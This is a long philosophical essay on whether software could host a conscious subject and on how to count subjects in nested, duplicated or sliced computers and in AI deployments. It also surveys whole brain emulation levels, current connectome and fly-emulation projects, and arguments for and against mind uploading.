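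The three operations never happen together, but by the third step all three results are in memory at once. Even one processor can satisfy Chord if stored states can be ingredients, but not if the ingredients have to be active, as in Bennett's model of contributors. Bennett also grants that real machines aren't perfectly sequential, since many parts of a chip are active at once, so we would need to know which kind of activity matters.

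Bennett tentatively prefers Chord because consciousness seems to go with coordinated activity. In 2007, Lucia Melloni and colleagues found that words people consciously saw produced more synchrony between distant parts of the cortex than words they missed, although local activity was similar. Other researchers found that in deep sleep, the brain's response to a magnetic pulse stays local instead of spreading. Bennett says these findings don't prove Chord. Synchronised rhythms in the brain have cycles lasting tens of milliseconds, while a spike lasts about one, so two spikes in the same cycle need not overlap. Functionalists, too, would expect consciousness to fade when parts of the brain stop communicating.

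Bennett's *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* adds the condition that the ingredients must influence one another within a limited time. This would limit a subject's size to roughly the distance a signal can travel in that time. A nerve signal moving at ten metres a second, a fairly ordinary speed, covers a metre in a tenth of a second. Electronic signals are much faster, so a computer could be far larger and still meet this condition.

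Dennett's account of perception supports Arpeggio. In the colour phi illusion, a red spot flashes and then a green one flashes nearby. People report a single spot that moves and turns green on the way, even though the brain had no information about the green before the second flash. *A metageometric enquiry concerning time, space, and quantum physics* (2008) explains Dennett's conclusion that the brain doesn't have to use time to represent time. A computer could then represent red and the note as simultaneous while computing one after the other, just as a novelist describes simultaneous events in successive sentences.

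The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Experience and Time* that experience itself has a structure in time, as do the things it represents. If the experiences of red and the note must happen together, it isn't enough to represent red and the note as simultaneous. But someone who thinks software can host a subject could reply that the experiences happen together once both results are in memory. Dennett's account makes Arpeggio easier to accept, but it mainly explains what people judge and report, and a supporter of Chord can accept that explanation.

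### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can accept nearly everything Pearce says about the separateness of bits and still reject his third step. In their view, experiences belong to one subject when their contents are jointly available for report, memory and action. The football fan can say that the player in red shouted, remember the colour and the shout as parts of one event, and turn towards the player because of both. If one system could use only the colour and another only the shout, neither would have the whole experience. On this account, unity is a relation between events that can be physically separate.

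A program can have this kind of unity. In an accurate simulation of a brain, signals about colour and sound jointly affect what the simulated woman says, remembers and does. An engineer could test this by changing the colour alone, the sound alone and then both. If her answers depended on the combination in the right ways, the information would be jointly available to her. The processor could handle the two signals at different times, as long as both results were available when she used them.

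Split-brain patients offer some support for this view. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the cortex. Afterwards, many patients can't say whether a picture on the left matches one on the right, although they can respond to each. The cut removes a route for information, but the halves still lie next to each other and their electromagnetic fields still overlap. This suggests that connections do more than proximity or a shared field to unite what a person perceives. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some patients can still report when something appears anywhere in view, and researchers disagree about whether split-brain patients have one stream of experience or two.

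The functionalist account also suggests where a subject's boundary lies. An experience belongs to the simulated woman if she can use its content together with the rest, so a notebook in her pocket isn't part of her mind before she reads it. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that causal connections don't stop at any clear point, and that any threshold for their strength would be arbitrary. A functionalist can reply that the boundary of a subject is vague, like the edge of a storm. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think our own experience has a sharp boundary, at least sometimes, but this is hard to check by introspection because we can't compare what is inside our experience with what is just outside it. The more serious problem with vague boundaries is that in some cases there might be no fact about whether a pain belongs to someone.

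The two sides therefore disagree about whether unified experience requires a unified physical state. In a passage quoted on BLTC Research, one of Pearce's websites, Tegmark compares thoughts to ocean waves, which we treat as objects even though the water only bobs up and down. He concludes that there is no binding problem. Pearce answers that Tegmark has taken the sight of the ocean for granted, because separate neurons would first have to produce a unified view of it. Joint availability explains why someone would say that their experience is unified, but not why its parts feel as though they go together. Functionalists have to either treat joint availability and felt unity as the same thing or add a law that connects them.

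Pearce's first step faces the problem that Twin Tononi posed for IIT, because a micro-experiential zombie would also insist that it could see 22 players at once. Pearce can reply that we know from having our experience that it is unified, and that in a brain the unified state itself causes the report. For the unified state to cause the report, superpositions lasting less than a trillionth of a second would have to affect which neurons fire, and no experiment has found that they do.

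## How many subjects a system with several levels would contain

If separate operations can form a subject, and a subject at one level of a system doesn't rule out subjects at other levels, one machine might contain several subjects at once. Critics object that it would then contain absurdly many, or that any way of counting them would be arbitrary. This is less of a problem for an ordinary upload. The Python machine has four levels, but only the simulated neurons are organised like a brain, so a functionalist has no reason to attribute a separate mind to the interpreter. Counting becomes difficult when a system made up of minds is itself organised like a mind, or when two parts of a machine run the same mind.

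### Minds made of minds

In Ned Block's imaginary nation, each citizen does the job of one neuron. Anyone who accepts that the nation has a mind must count one more subject than there are citizens. Hilary Putnam, still a functionalist in 1967, had tried to rule out such extra subjects that year by adding a clause to his account of pain, which said that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that can each feel pain. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single sufferer.

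Schwitzgebel thinks materialists face the same problem with real nations. As the philosopher François Kammerer explains in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, Schwitzgebel's argument assumes that anything with sufficiently complex organisation and behaviour is conscious. The United States, meaning its citizens acting together, takes in and processes a great deal of information, represents itself, and responds coherently to events. Most materialists think rabbits are conscious, and it is hard to name a relevant ability that rabbits have and the United States lacks.

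Putnam's clause would let materialists avoid this conclusion, but Schwitzgebel finds it arbitrary and thinks it gives the wrong answer in some imaginary cases. His "Antarean Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and act much like people, although they think about ten times more slowly. Instead of neurons, they have ten million insects in their heads and humps. If the insects feel anything, Putnam's clause implies that the Antheads don't. In an example from Block, tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and take over the jobs of some of your neurons. Under the clause, even one such creature would make you unconscious, although you would go on talking as before.

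Kammerer proposes a narrower rule. A whole lacks a conscious state that its organisation would normally give it if two conditions hold:

- Some part of it plays a role that requires conscious thoughts or feelings about the whole.
- If no part played such a role, the whole would lose the organisation that the state depends on.

The Antheads stay conscious because their insects know nothing about the creature they belong to and simple neurons could do the same work. The United States, by contrast, meets both conditions. Its citizens have views about what the country is and should do, and it couldn't act as it does if they didn't know it existed.

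The rule applies to one conscious state at a time. Suppose the tiny creatures in your brain are brilliant mathematicians who work together to make you talk about a theorem that no human could understand. Kammerer thinks you would keep your ordinary experiences and hear yourself speaking, but have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. The rule also fits Chalmers's answer to Searle, in which a demon updates slips of paper that together form a mind. Putnam's clause would rule out that mind because the demon is a conscious part of the system, but Kammerer's rule would allow it because a mindless processor could do the demon's job.

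Kammerer defends the rule as an application of Occam's razor. We don't think a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer's mind already explains what the puppet does, and citizens' minds likewise explain what a country does. This is a sensible way to decide whether a puppet's behaviour is evidence of a mind, but it is less persuasive against someone who already holds that the right organisation always produces experience. For that person, the rule reduces the number of subjects but adds an exception to a simple law.

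### Parts, attachments and hives

Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, find a similar problem in any theory that measures consciousness by a computational property. If a whole brain scores high enough to count as conscious, many of its parts probably will too. So will the brain plus some useless attachment, and so will a collection of brains. Edelman and Fekete point out elsewhere that a system with *N* elements has 2ᴺ subsystems. For a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, this number has about thirty billion digits.

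They suggest that only a system with a "systemic" property should count. Roughly, however we divide such a system in two, the scores of the halves running separately must not add up to the score of the whole. The system must also not be a part, in this sense, of anything larger. Suppose a brain scores 10 and each hemisphere alone scores 3. The hemispheres are then parts of one system. If the brain still scores 10 with a hat on, the hat isn't part of that system. Two bees that score 2 each and 4 together are two systems. But if a pheromone changed how their brains worked and the pair scored 5, the pair would be the conscious system and neither bee would be conscious on its own.

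This rule never puts one subject inside another, but its result depends on what counts as running separately. Fekete and colleagues acknowledge that a modeller could treat the sight and smell of other bees as inputs to a bee's brain, or could build the interaction into the equations that govern the brain. These choices call for different tests, which is awkward because they also insist that whether a system has experience can't depend on an observer's interpretation.

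### Splitting a computer in two

Even when everyone agrees about which organisation matters, duplicates raise the question of how many subjects there are. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) imagines two brains in exactly the same state. He uses "Duplication" for the view that there are two experiences and "Unification" for the view that there is only one.

He gives ethical and scientific reasons for Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so we could not object to the copying on those grounds. In an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably exists somewhere, we could never cause any new pain. Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. A large enough universe would also contain observers who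 mistakenly measure 3.1 degrees. We can normally trust the first reading because, if it is right, far more observers will get it. But if identical experiences count only once, this difference in numbers disappears.

These are good reasons to prefer Duplication, although it doesn't solve every problem about infinity. If infinitely many copies of a pain already exist, one more doesn't increase the total, but a defender of Duplication can at least say that the new pain is an additional experience.

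Bostrom then asks when a second experience would begin. He imagines a conscious program, which includes the person's simulated surroundings, running on a computer made of copper wires. He first imagines a plane running lengthwise through each wire, then puts a thin insulating sheet along that plane, and finally moves the halves apart. He divides the memory and logic gates the same way. Drawing an imaginary plane changes nothing, and moving parts that are already insulated shouldn't matter either, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Before that, if one half of a wire were blocked, current would flow through the other half. Afterwards, the two halves of the computer could respond differently to different inputs.

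This test also suggests that the levels in a stack don't each add a copy of the person at the top. The simulated neurons can't do one thing while the transistors running them do another, so they aren't independent the way the two halves of the wires are.

In *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (2022), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy design a computer that could do the splitting at the press of a button. Flowing water represents a 1 and no water represents a 0. In an AND gate, two jets collide and fall into an output pipe, while a single jet shoots past the pipe into a drain. Swapping the output and the drain makes an XOR gate. With enough of these gates and enough memory, the machine can run any program.

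A thin sheet can slide lengthwise through every pipe and gate of a water computer, dividing the water into two thinner streams that each perform the same computation. Food colouring added to one stream doesn't reach the other. Removing the sheet merges the streams again. The amount of water stays the same, but theories differ about how many subjects there are.

| View | Sheet out | Sheet in | Reason |
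|---|---|---|---|
| Each run of a program has its own experience | 1 | 2 | The halves no longer affect each other. |
| Identical computations share one experience | 1 | 1 | Both halves carry out the same computation. |
| Integrated information theory, if the gates form a single complex | 1 | 2 | Each half has the causal structure that the whole had. |
| Field theories | No simulated person | No simulated person | Experience depends on a physical field, and cutting a suitable field would leave two weaker ones. |
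| There is only one subject in the universe | 1 | 1 | Every experience belongs to that subject. |

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the first result a "consciousness-multiplying exploit". Ten rounds of slicing would turn one subject into 1,024, and removing the sheets would turn them back into one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think many people will find it hard to accept that rich experiences could come and go so easily, or that their number could grow without any added matter.

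However, the number of things of a kind often changes without a change in mass. Cutting a bar magnet across the middle produces two magnets, each with a north and a south pole. Tomasik makes a similar point about Bostrom's wires in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, saying that consciousness has no conservation law like those for mass and energy. The sheet, though thin, also cuts every connection between the halves. The button raises a harder problem, because if ending a subject's existence is wrong, pulling out the sheet might be a kind of killing, even though one half continues exactly as before.

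Anyone who says that identical computations share one experience has to explain what happens when the halves begin to differ. If the slightest difference creates a second subject, disturbing one drop of water creates extra subjects even more easily than the sheet does. Requiring a larger difference only delays the second subject's sudden appearance. If the second subject emerges gradually, it is unclear which half contributes the extra fraction. Counting identical computations as one subject also has the strange consequence that it might seem right to make someone's pain worse. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are in nearly identical states of suffering. Worsening Carol's pain so that all three states were identical would leave one sufferer instead of three.

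### Fractions of an experience

Bostrom's own view also leads to fractional numbers of experiences. He considers insulation that lets signals through at random. If it lets most of them through, the two halves keep influencing each other and can't act independently, whereas there are two experiences if it lets none through. He suggests that between these extremes there may be, say, 1.78 experiences of exactly the same kind.

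Bostrom argues that even a single computer could have a fraction of an experience. Suppose its gates follow their rules only 99% of the time. A run of 1,000 steps would be free of mistakes about once in 23,000 attempts. On such a run, the machine goes through every step of a program that would produce experience on reliable hardware. If the gates had been perfectly reliable, the program would certainly have run, whereas if their outputs had been random, the machine would only have imitated it by chance. There is no plausible point between these two cases at which experience would suddenly vanish, so Bostrom concludes that its quantity falls smoothly as the gates become less reliable.

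0.3 of a pain would feel exactly like a whole one to the subject. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do. He uses this idea against Chalmers's fading qualia argument. If the quantity of Joe's experience fell while its quality stayed the same, the uniforms would still look bright red to him, and he wouldn't be wrong about anything. This is a gap in Chalmers's argument, but it gives little support to the claim that silicon lacks experience, because the quantity falls in Bostrom's example when the parts become unreliable, while Chalmers's chips work as well as the neurons they replace.

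### Six counts for one machine

Suppose 1,000 emulated people, each in a different state, exchange messages in a way that simulates one further mind. Two processors run the entire program in lockstep, each with its own copy of everything and the same inputs. Combining three rules for counting nested subjects with two rules for counting duplicates gives six counts.

| Rule for nesting | Identical runs share their subjects | Each run has its own subjects |
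|---|---|---|
| Only the further mind is a subject | 1 | 2 |
| Only the 1,000 people are subjects | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The people and the further mind are all subjects | 1,001 | 2,002 |

Putnam's clause, as he meant it, excludes the further mind and gives 1,000 or 2,000 subjects. Kammerer's rule gives the same result if the further mind works only because the people think about it and plan what it should do. If they follow simple local instructions that a machine could follow, his rule also allows the further mind, giving 1,001 or 2,002. Under the proposal by Fekete and colleagues, the people might all stop being separate subjects if their messages made them parts of one system, leaving 1 or 2. IIT's exclusion postulate could in principle select either the people or the further mind, if they scored high enough.

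Bostrom would count each processor separately. But some machines combine the results from two processors after every operation. For these, he would probably count only one set of subjects, because neither processor would compute independently for long enough to support a separate experience. If an imperfect connection produced 1.78 sets, the last row would give about 1,782 subjects.

The people who give these different answers could agree about every voltage in both processors. That makes the count look arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out a correct answer. The rules are different claims about how experience depends on physical systems, and in this example we have no independent way to check any of them.

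### Counts with no exact answer

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* that a system may not always contain an exact number of subjects. Suppose surgeons join two people's brains one connection at a time until there is a single subject. If the number were always exactly one or two, one tiny connection would have to make the difference. They find it more plausible that some stages fall between one subject and two. They describe a similar case with an AI system in orbit and 200 robots on a planet below, each with its own processor. Depending on how closely the parts are connected, there might be one subject, 201, or an indefinite number in between.

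Some living things may contain more than one subject. An octopus's eight arms act partly on their own, so the animal might contain one subject or nine. The Hogan twins, two sisters whose brains are joined, have different personalities but can report each other's sensations.

Many people find a partly separate subject impossible to imagine. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply that we should expect this, because imagining two experiences side by side already unites them in one mind, so it can't show us what it would be like for them to be only partly united. Their reply removes one objection to indefinite counts, but it doesn't show that partly separate subjects exist. Someone who thinks the unity of experience is a basic feature of the world, and that basic features are never vague, still has a reason to insist on an exact number of subjects.

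Even if they are right, indefiniteness doesn't explain the six counts. The disagreement is about which rule is true, and nothing about how the people or processors are organised is borderline. The 1,000 people aren't partly joined, and the processors aren't partly connected.

Brains also contain overlapping candidates for a subject. A brain that lost any one neuron would still be conscious, and its other neurons already work almost exactly as they would after the loss. A brain with 86 billion neurons therefore contains 86 billion slightly smaller systems that seem to qualify as subjects, as well as the whole brain. The philosopher Jonathan Simon calls this puzzle about conscious beings "the hard problem of the many".

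We can say that a cloud has no exact edge and that the word "cloud" doesn't specify one of the possible boundaries. That answer is harder to accept for subjects, since the number of people in pain shouldn't depend on how we use a word. The puzzle shows that biological subjects need a counting rule too, so critics can't reject software subjects merely for needing one. But the overlapping parts of a brain would all have nearly the same experience, so treating them as one person does little harm. By contrast, the emulated people and the further mind might have nothing in common, as when one of the people is in agony while the further mind is enjoying a joke.

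Tomasik responds that what has mass is a matter of fact, but what counts as suffering is partly for us to choose. He adds that we should give similar concern to things that differ only in trivial ways. Concern can come in degrees, so someone who takes this view could gradually give more weight to the second half of the water computer as the sheet slides in. They could also give some weight to the further mind without deciding whether it is exactly one subject.

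This may be a good way to act when we don't know the count. But it answers the objection only if there is no further fact to discover, because if the further mind really is in agony, choosing to care about it less won't reduce its pain.

### Models, threads and instances

The same question already arises for AI systems that people talk to. According to Chandaria and colleagues, Chalmers (2026) distinguishes four things that a user might be talking to:

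- the *model*, which many users share;
- a *hardware instance*, which is one copy running on particular machines;
- a *thread*, which belongs to the memory and context of one conversation;
- a *virtual instance*, which can continue from one conversation to another.

Suppose a company runs one model on 10,000 sets of chips, which handle a million conversations at once. There would be one model, 10,000 hardware instances and a million threads. Chalmers thinks the user is best understood as talking to a virtual instance when a single model is involved, and to a thread when several models take turns behind what looks like one conversational partner.

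The philosopher Derek Shiller asks how many minds a cluster of graphics chips could hold. The answer is less obvious because companies often spread one model over several chips and process requests from many users in a single batch, so no conversation has its own separate hardware. If one of these systems were conscious, we could disagree about the number of subjects by a factor of a million, though none of this shows that any of them is conscious.

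### Whether a strange count is an impossible one

The objection doesn't refute the claim that software can host a subject. All six counts include at least one subject, since even the rules that exclude the 1,000 people allow the further mind. The objection challenges coexistence more strongly, which only the third row of the table accepts in full. But totals of 1,001 and 2,002 are surprising without being contradictory. To refute coexistence, a critic would have to show that a subject can't have other subjects as parts, and the anti-nesting rules either assume this or support it by appealing to simplicity.

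Denying that software can host a subject doesn't guarantee a sensible count either. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel argues that every approach to consciousness has implications that conflict sharply with common sense. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious could still have to decide how many subjects there are in a nation of people, a pair of joined brains, or an ordinary head, which contains overlapping candidates.

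Accepting coexistence does create a problem, which is most serious in arguments that add subjects up. If the 1,000 people and the further mind were all in equal pain, someone who gave each subject the same moral weight would find 2,002 times as much suffering under one pair of rules as under another. Studying the machine more closely wouldn't solve this problem, so that person would need a reason for choosing a rule before deciding how much it mattered to switch the machine off.

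## What follows for mind uploading

For someone considering uploading, whether a machine would contain a subject with their experiences matters more than how many subjects it could contain. The usual proposal is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its workings. Other proposals involve building the copy out of artificial neurons, or replacing the neurons in a living brain one at a time. The objections to the level assumption affect these kinds of upload differently.

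### From a brain to a running program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out a procedure that later work still largely follows:

1. *Scan.* Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so they must make any recordings of its activity first.
2. *Reconstruct.* Software aligns the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, while people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.
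3. *Model.* Researchers choose equations for the neurons and synapses, then use the map and the recordings to set values such as the strength of each connection.
4. *Run.* A computer updates the model step by step, and other programs supply a simulated body and surroundings.

Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a list of the brain's parts, with the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, would be enough to emulate a brain without a theory of how it produces thought.

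*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal causes at some level of detail, from a simulation, which only needs to reproduce its outward behaviour. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

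Sandberg and Bostrom also list criteria for success. The early ones are a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts. The later ones are a model that sleeps and wakes as brains do, then one that behaves like a human being, and then one with most of a particular person's memories and skills. At that stage, an emulation might do the person's job and convince their friends that it is them. An emulation can meet these criteria only if the brain has a closed or nearly closed level, but the criteria don't depend on any view about consciousness.

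The next criterion, "mind emulation", is the first to depend on the level assumption. The program must host a subject, and that subject's experiences must match the original brain's in kind. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this presupposes multiple realisability, by which they mean that the same mental state can occur in different physical systems. A last criterion requires the emulation to be a continuation of the original person. Warby (2021), in *A Critical Enquiry into the Metaphysics for Mind Uploading*, gives similar requirements: the mind must be physical without being tied to one material, and a person must be able to continue through psychology alone.

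### Eleven levels of detail

At a 2007 workshop in Oxford, John Fiala proposed a scale of levels for emulating a brain. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, which they regard as very rough, of what each level would need for a human brain. The last column shows how long a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take to emulate one second of the brain's activity.

| Level | Finest detail in the model | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second in real time | Time to run one second |
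|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functional modules | No estimate | No estimate | – |
| 2 | Brain regions and their connections | 0.00003 | No estimate | – |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 seconds |
| 4 | Spikes of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 1 second |
| 5 | Voltages and ion channels in parts of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | Concentrations of transmitters and products of metabolism | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 116 days |
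| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 3.2 years |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 32 years |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 32,000 years |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁷ years |
| 11 | Quantum states | No estimate | No estimate | – |

The jump at level 10 comes mostly from timing, because a model of individual molecules needs about 10¹⁵ updates a second, compared with a million at level 9. Most people at the workshop thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought the first emulations might need some elements from levels 8 and 9.

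Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century. They estimated that a million dollars would buy the processing for level 4 between 2019 and 2042, depending on how quickly computers improved. The early date was too optimistic. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost far more than a million dollars, performs a little over 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than half what level 4 needs.

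### Maps and models in 2026

Researchers have complete connectomes only for small animals, and they have never recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The table is based mainly on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Connectome | Recording of single cells | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten complete ones | About half the neurons at once | Basic behaviour in a simulated body |
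| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Whole-brain models that predict parts of feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Particular circuits, such as those that control the eyes |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons in the cortex | Large parts of the cortex, with mostly inferred wiring |
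| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Networks as large as the cortex, without any person's wiring |

The human sample contains about 16,000 cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would require at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

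However, mapping brains is becoming much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost around $100 per neuron. At that price, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would cost more than $7 billion and could take 17 years. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates about five years and $100 million, or roughly $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $120 billion, although human neurons are larger and harder to trace. *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that some readers will probably live to see a human brain running on a computer.

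A cheap map of the brain wouldn't be enough, because nobody can yet predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and connections alone. Researchers would also have to record neurons in a living brain as it works, whereas they can take years to slice and image a dead one. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of whole mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports that a recent review led by Ruohan Zhang also identifies measurement, more than computing power, as the main limit. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* reported a plan to collect brain data for five years and train a model on them. A model that only learned to match the recordings would be a simulation rather than an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's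 sense.

Brain simulation is now limited more by data than by computing power. The mouse model on Fugaku has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Tangermann's *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* describes a German team that showed it could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cortex has. But the mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny points out that matching the brain's size does not make a network a simulation of the brain.

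The most publicised attempt at an upload so far is of a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and some 50 million connections, which exchanges signals with a simulated body every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly follows a taste to a piece of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. Its neurons are at level 4, with no shape and few kinds of ion channel, and the model leaves out hunger, hormones and nearly all learning. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from its brain to its body. Eon used only a few of them and set by hand how strongly each affected the body. Separate controllers, trained on recordings of real flies, moved the legs.

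*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that such behaviour proves little. The researchers connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body, linking 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. Only the added network learned, and they say that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well as the worm's.

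In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says it is unclear whether Eon's fly is more accurate than a random network. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that it isn't a full copy of a fly. A newer connectome, published in *Nature* in June 2026, could help model the connection between brain and body because it records which organs and muscles the neurons serve. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, this map suggests that local loops within each body part control much of what a fly does, with only weak influence from the central brain.

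### Four kinds of upload

Suppose that these practical problems were solved, and that someone could choose among four kinds of upload:

- a *neuron-level emulation*, which runs a model at level 4 or 5 on ordinary processors;
- a *molecule-level emulation*, which runs a model at level 10 on the same processors, however long it takes;
- *brain-like hardware*, which has a separate physical device for each neuron, with direct connections between the devices;
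- *gradual replacement*, in which surgeons exchange the neurons in a living brain for similar devices, a few at a time.

Each row of the table assumes that one objection is right and the others are wrong.

| Objection | Neuron-level emulation | Molecule-level emulation | Brain-like hardware | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which program runs depends on a describer | No simulated person | No simulated person | A subject is possible, but because of the physics and not the program | As for brain-like hardware |
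| The brain's neural level leaks | A subject, but perhaps with different experiences | Answers the objection if the model is accurate | A subject, but perhaps with different experiences | The devices may not work properly among living cells |
| Only one level can be conscious, as in IIT | No simulated person | No simulated person | A subject is possible if the devices and their links are integrated enough | As for brain-like hardware, unless an outside computer does the work |
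| Separate operations can't form one subject | No subject | No subject | No subject if unity needs quantum coherence; possible if it needs only simultaneous activity | The same once replacement is complete |
| There would be too many subjects | Doesn't rule out the person, but copies are easy to make | The same | Copies need new hardware | Leaves no separate copy |

A molecule-level emulation changes the outcome in only one row, the one on leaks, because the model now includes the chemistry that affects the neurons. If a program's states exist only for someone who interprets them, a longer program has the same problem. The exclusion argument depends on physical connections, as in the 117-gate computer, and a more detailed brain model would run on the same clocks and shared circuits. A simulated molecule consists of separate bits, as a simulated neuron does. Even if the model included quantum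 coherence or an electromagnetic field, the memory would hold numbers that describe them, and Pearce or Gómez-Emilsson would still say that the physical state was missing. More detail also doesn't meet the requirement that a subject have a living body, because a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

Simulating the brain in more detail could even make an upload less likely to be conscious. Bennett suggests that the ingredients of an experience may have to be active at the same time. On a machine that could run the neuron-level model in real time, a molecule-level model would spread one second of experience over more than twenty million times the age of the universe.

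The gain from finer detail may be modest even for someone who takes leaks seriously. Suppose a person gives each of the first four objections a 20% chance of being right and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are wrong is then 0.8⁴, or 41%. Modeling in finer detail removes the objection about leaks, which raises the chance to 0.8³, or 51%, but it takes about 10²⁵ times as much computation. The objections aren't independent, because several of them come from doubts about functionalism. If they tend to be right or wrong together, the starting chance is higher than 41%, and removing one objection raises it by less.

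Brain-like hardware is less vulnerable to the exclusion objection, since IIT doesn't rule out a conscious silicon brain, and to Bennett's worry about timing. But a chip described as brain-like can still have the bottleneck that counts against consciousness under IIT. IBM's TrueNorth chip, for instance, has circuits that each update 256 artificial neurons in turn. Each device would also have to be an integrated whole in its own right, and a small digital computer that imitated a neuron might not be one. Leaks are harder to fix in such hardware than in software, because a new variable may require a new physical part in every device.

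Gradual replacement produces much the same machine, so it gets much the same results once it is complete, though surgeons could notice some failures early. If the devices ignored a chemical that mattered, the patient might become confused or lose a skill, and the surgeons could stop. But if exclusion or the need for a unified physical state removed the patient's experience, nothing in their behaviour would show it, for the same reason that nobody would notice Joe's fading qualia.

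### What writers on uploading conclude

Chalmers is the most optimistic of the philosophers who have written at length about uploading. He thinks a good enough upload would be conscious, but he is less sure that it would be the same person as the original, so he would prefer a gradual upload. *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (Wang, 2026) presents his argument that a gradual upload preserves identity. Surgeons replace the brain of a man called Dave with chips, 1% at a time, producing a series from Dave₀ to Dave₁₀₀. If each Dave is the same person as the next, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave₀. The case for that premise is that each step is small, and ordinary brains also lose cells and replace their materials. But the argument assumes that someone is conscious at every stage, so it can't persuade anyone who thinks the chips would remove experience.

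Gualtiero Piccinini makes three objections to uploading in "The Myth of Mind Uploading". He thinks it implausible that we could build a realistic simulation of a human brain, and implausible that such a simulation would have a mind like ours. He also denies that the original person would survive, even if the simulation did have such a mind. Wang reports that Piccinini's doubts rest on the brain's causal mechanisms, which operate at several levels and resist reduction, and that they also apply to gradual replacement. The evidence that neural levels are not cleanly separated supports his first objection, but it supports the second only if a more accurate simulation would also lack a mind, which requires a separate argument.

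Eric Mandelbaum's "Everything and More" (2022) is also sceptical. He grants that optimism is understandable, because many philosophers accept that the mind is computational and mapping the brain's connections is a well-funded science. But he concludes that emulation is no more promising than other speculative routes to superintelligence, and he similarly doubts that uploading is a route to immortality. The digital sphinx supports part of his caution, because its connectome and body mechanics were accurate but its makers learned nothing about either animal from it.

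Wang's own argument uses mortal computation, which can't be separated from its hardware. He says it needs a constant supply of energy, depends on the peculiarities and history of one physical system, and decays with that system. He thinks consciousness has all three features, which creates a dilemma for uploading. If the upload isn't conscious, its survival is worth nothing to the original person. If it is conscious, its experience comes from its own hardware and history, so that experience belongs to the upload, not to the original person.

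Computers also use energy and wear out, so the first and third features don't count against them, and the argument depends on the second. Wang supports it by noting that experience always belongs to a particular subject. This is equally true of a person before and after a night's sleep, so we can't use it to determine which changes replace one subject with another.

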